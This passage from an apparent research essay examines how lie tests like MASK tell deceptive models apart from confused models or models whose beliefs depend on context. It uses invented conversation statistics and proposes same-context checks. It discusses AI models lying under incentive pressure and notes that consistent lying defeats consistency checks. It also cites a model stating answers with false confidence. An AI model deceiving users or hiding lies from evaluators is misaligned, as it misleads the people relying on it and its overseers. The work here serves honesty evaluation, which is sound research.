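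| Paraphrase but keep the incentive | The false answer remains | Clearer wording often removes the error | Equally clear wordings may get different answers |
| Reverse the order of the questions | The answers still suit the incentive | Errors may follow a question's position or the previous answer | The question or setting that comes first may decide the later answers |
| Ask the questions together | The false answers fit together | The model often notices the conflict and corrects it | Later answers fit the first one, whichever it was |

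Changing the incentive is the most informative of these, provided the setting stays the same. MASK changes both at once, since its pressure prompts usually add a new role as well as a reason to lie.

Take the student and the press office again, with three invented models. The question is whether the US poverty rate was above 11% in 2020, and each figure is the percentage of yeses in 200 separate conversations:

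| Conversation | Deceptive model | Confused model | Model with no single belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, no preferred answer | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Press office, prefers a low figure | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Press office, no preferred answer | 94 | 7 | 7 |
| Press office, prefers a high figure | 95 | 8 | 6 |
| Student, prefers a low figure | 9 | 95 | 94 |
| Press office, prefers a low figure, question names the official measure | 6 | 93 | 8 |

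A test like MASK would use only the top two rows, with the student's conversation as the neutral one. For each model, three neutral answers would all be yes 88% of the time (0.96³), and the press office answer would be no 94% of the time. So if the related questions raised no problem, the test would record a lie in about 83% of attempts for every model.

The other rows distinguish the three models. The deceptive model's answer follows the preferred figure in both settings. The confused model interprets a press office question as being about the supplemental poverty measure (about 9%), but it answers correctly when the question names the official measure. The model without a single belief answers no in the press office regardless of which answer the office wants or how clear the question is. Resampling does not distinguish the models because each one's answers are steady across samples.

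Asking the student's and the journalist's questions in one conversation would be less useful here, because any of the three models might make its second answer consistent with its first. A real model is also likely to be a mixture, with some answers depending on the incentive and others on the setting.

### Where these predictions fail

A model that lies consistently will pass every consistency check. If the deceptive model also told students that the rate was below 11%, MASK would classify it as honest but with an inaccurate belief. Related questions make such a lie harder to keep up, since anyone can calculate the rate from the number of poor people and the size of the population, but a capable model could falsify those figures too. Errors concentrated where they benefit someone would be suspicious, but biased training data could cause the same pattern.

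Even the neutral prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", sets up a role, and B is what a model says in that role. A better check would measure the belief in several settings without pressure, including a press office with no stake in the answer. In the invented case, the deceptive model would still show the same belief across these settings, but the other two would not give a steady answer. MASK could then classify those two as having no belief instead of as lying.

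Because the incentive is also part of the context, it might move a model's credence towards whatever the instructions favour, much as people come to believe what suits them. Yamin and colleagues found that payoffs in the prompt also changed the probabilities their models stated. A model whose credence moved in this way would give the same figures as the deceptive model while sincerely stating what it believed at the time.

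Roles cause a similar difficulty. The prompt that told Gemini it was Qwen seems to have changed what Gemini believed, so its answer could be sincere even if it contradicted what Gemini would say under other prompts. Excluding obvious role-play, as xAI does, avoids some false accusations. But a model that writes a press statement is also playing a role, and its readers take the statement as true. Whether the statement is a lie depends on both the model and what the readers know. Ren and colleagues found that adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models by about 12 and 9 percentage points. The instruction may have either discouraged lying or changed the role the models were playing.

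A contextuality test would not help with any of this, since its verdict says nothing about intent.

### What a lie test can claim if belief depends on context

If belief depends on the context c, the condition for a lie becomes

S_c ≠ B_c

where both come from the same context. MASK already contains examples that nearly meet this condition. In 274 of the 1,000 public examples, the prompt itself supplies the fact. If a model's instructions tell it privately that a product has a fault, and it tells a customer that there is none, the statement contradicts information in the same conversation. This needs no assumption about what the model believes in other conversations, though the model must still have taken the instructions as true. Scores for these examples would be easier to interpret if developers reported them separately.

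For facts that come from the weights, a researcher could add a second task to the same conversation that depends on the fact but gives the model no reason to answer falsely. For example, the press office might also ask the model for an internal budget based on the official poverty rate. Suppose that in 100 conversations the model tells the journalist no 94 times, and in 88 of those it bases the budget on 11.4%. Using that figure while telling the journalist the opposite is good evidence of a lie. If it had used 9% in the budget as well, a mistaken or context-dependent belief would be more likely. The researcher should put the budget request first in half of the conversations, in case the earlier answer influences the later one. Adding the budget request changes the context slightly, because the budget has a different reader, but much less than starting a new conversation with new instructions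 would.

A yes-or-no comparison also misses false confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. If its credence was 0.6 and it said "definitely yes", S and B would match, and MASK would classify the answer as honest. Detecting this requires measuring the model's credence in the same context, which is harder than eliciting a yes or no.

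Even without evidence from the same context, a lie test can show that a model's statement under pressure contradicts what it says without pressure. That matters to the journalist, who gets a false answer whatever the cause. The developer also needs to know the cause, because the remedies differ. A confused model may only need a clearer question, while a deceptive one needs training or supervision that removes the benefit of lying. If the answer depends on the setting, training for consistency may help. *Illusions of Confidence?* reports that a model trained to give the same answers about newly learned facts with and without surrounding text averaged 60.6% accuracy under interference, compared with 33.4% for the best ordinary training method.
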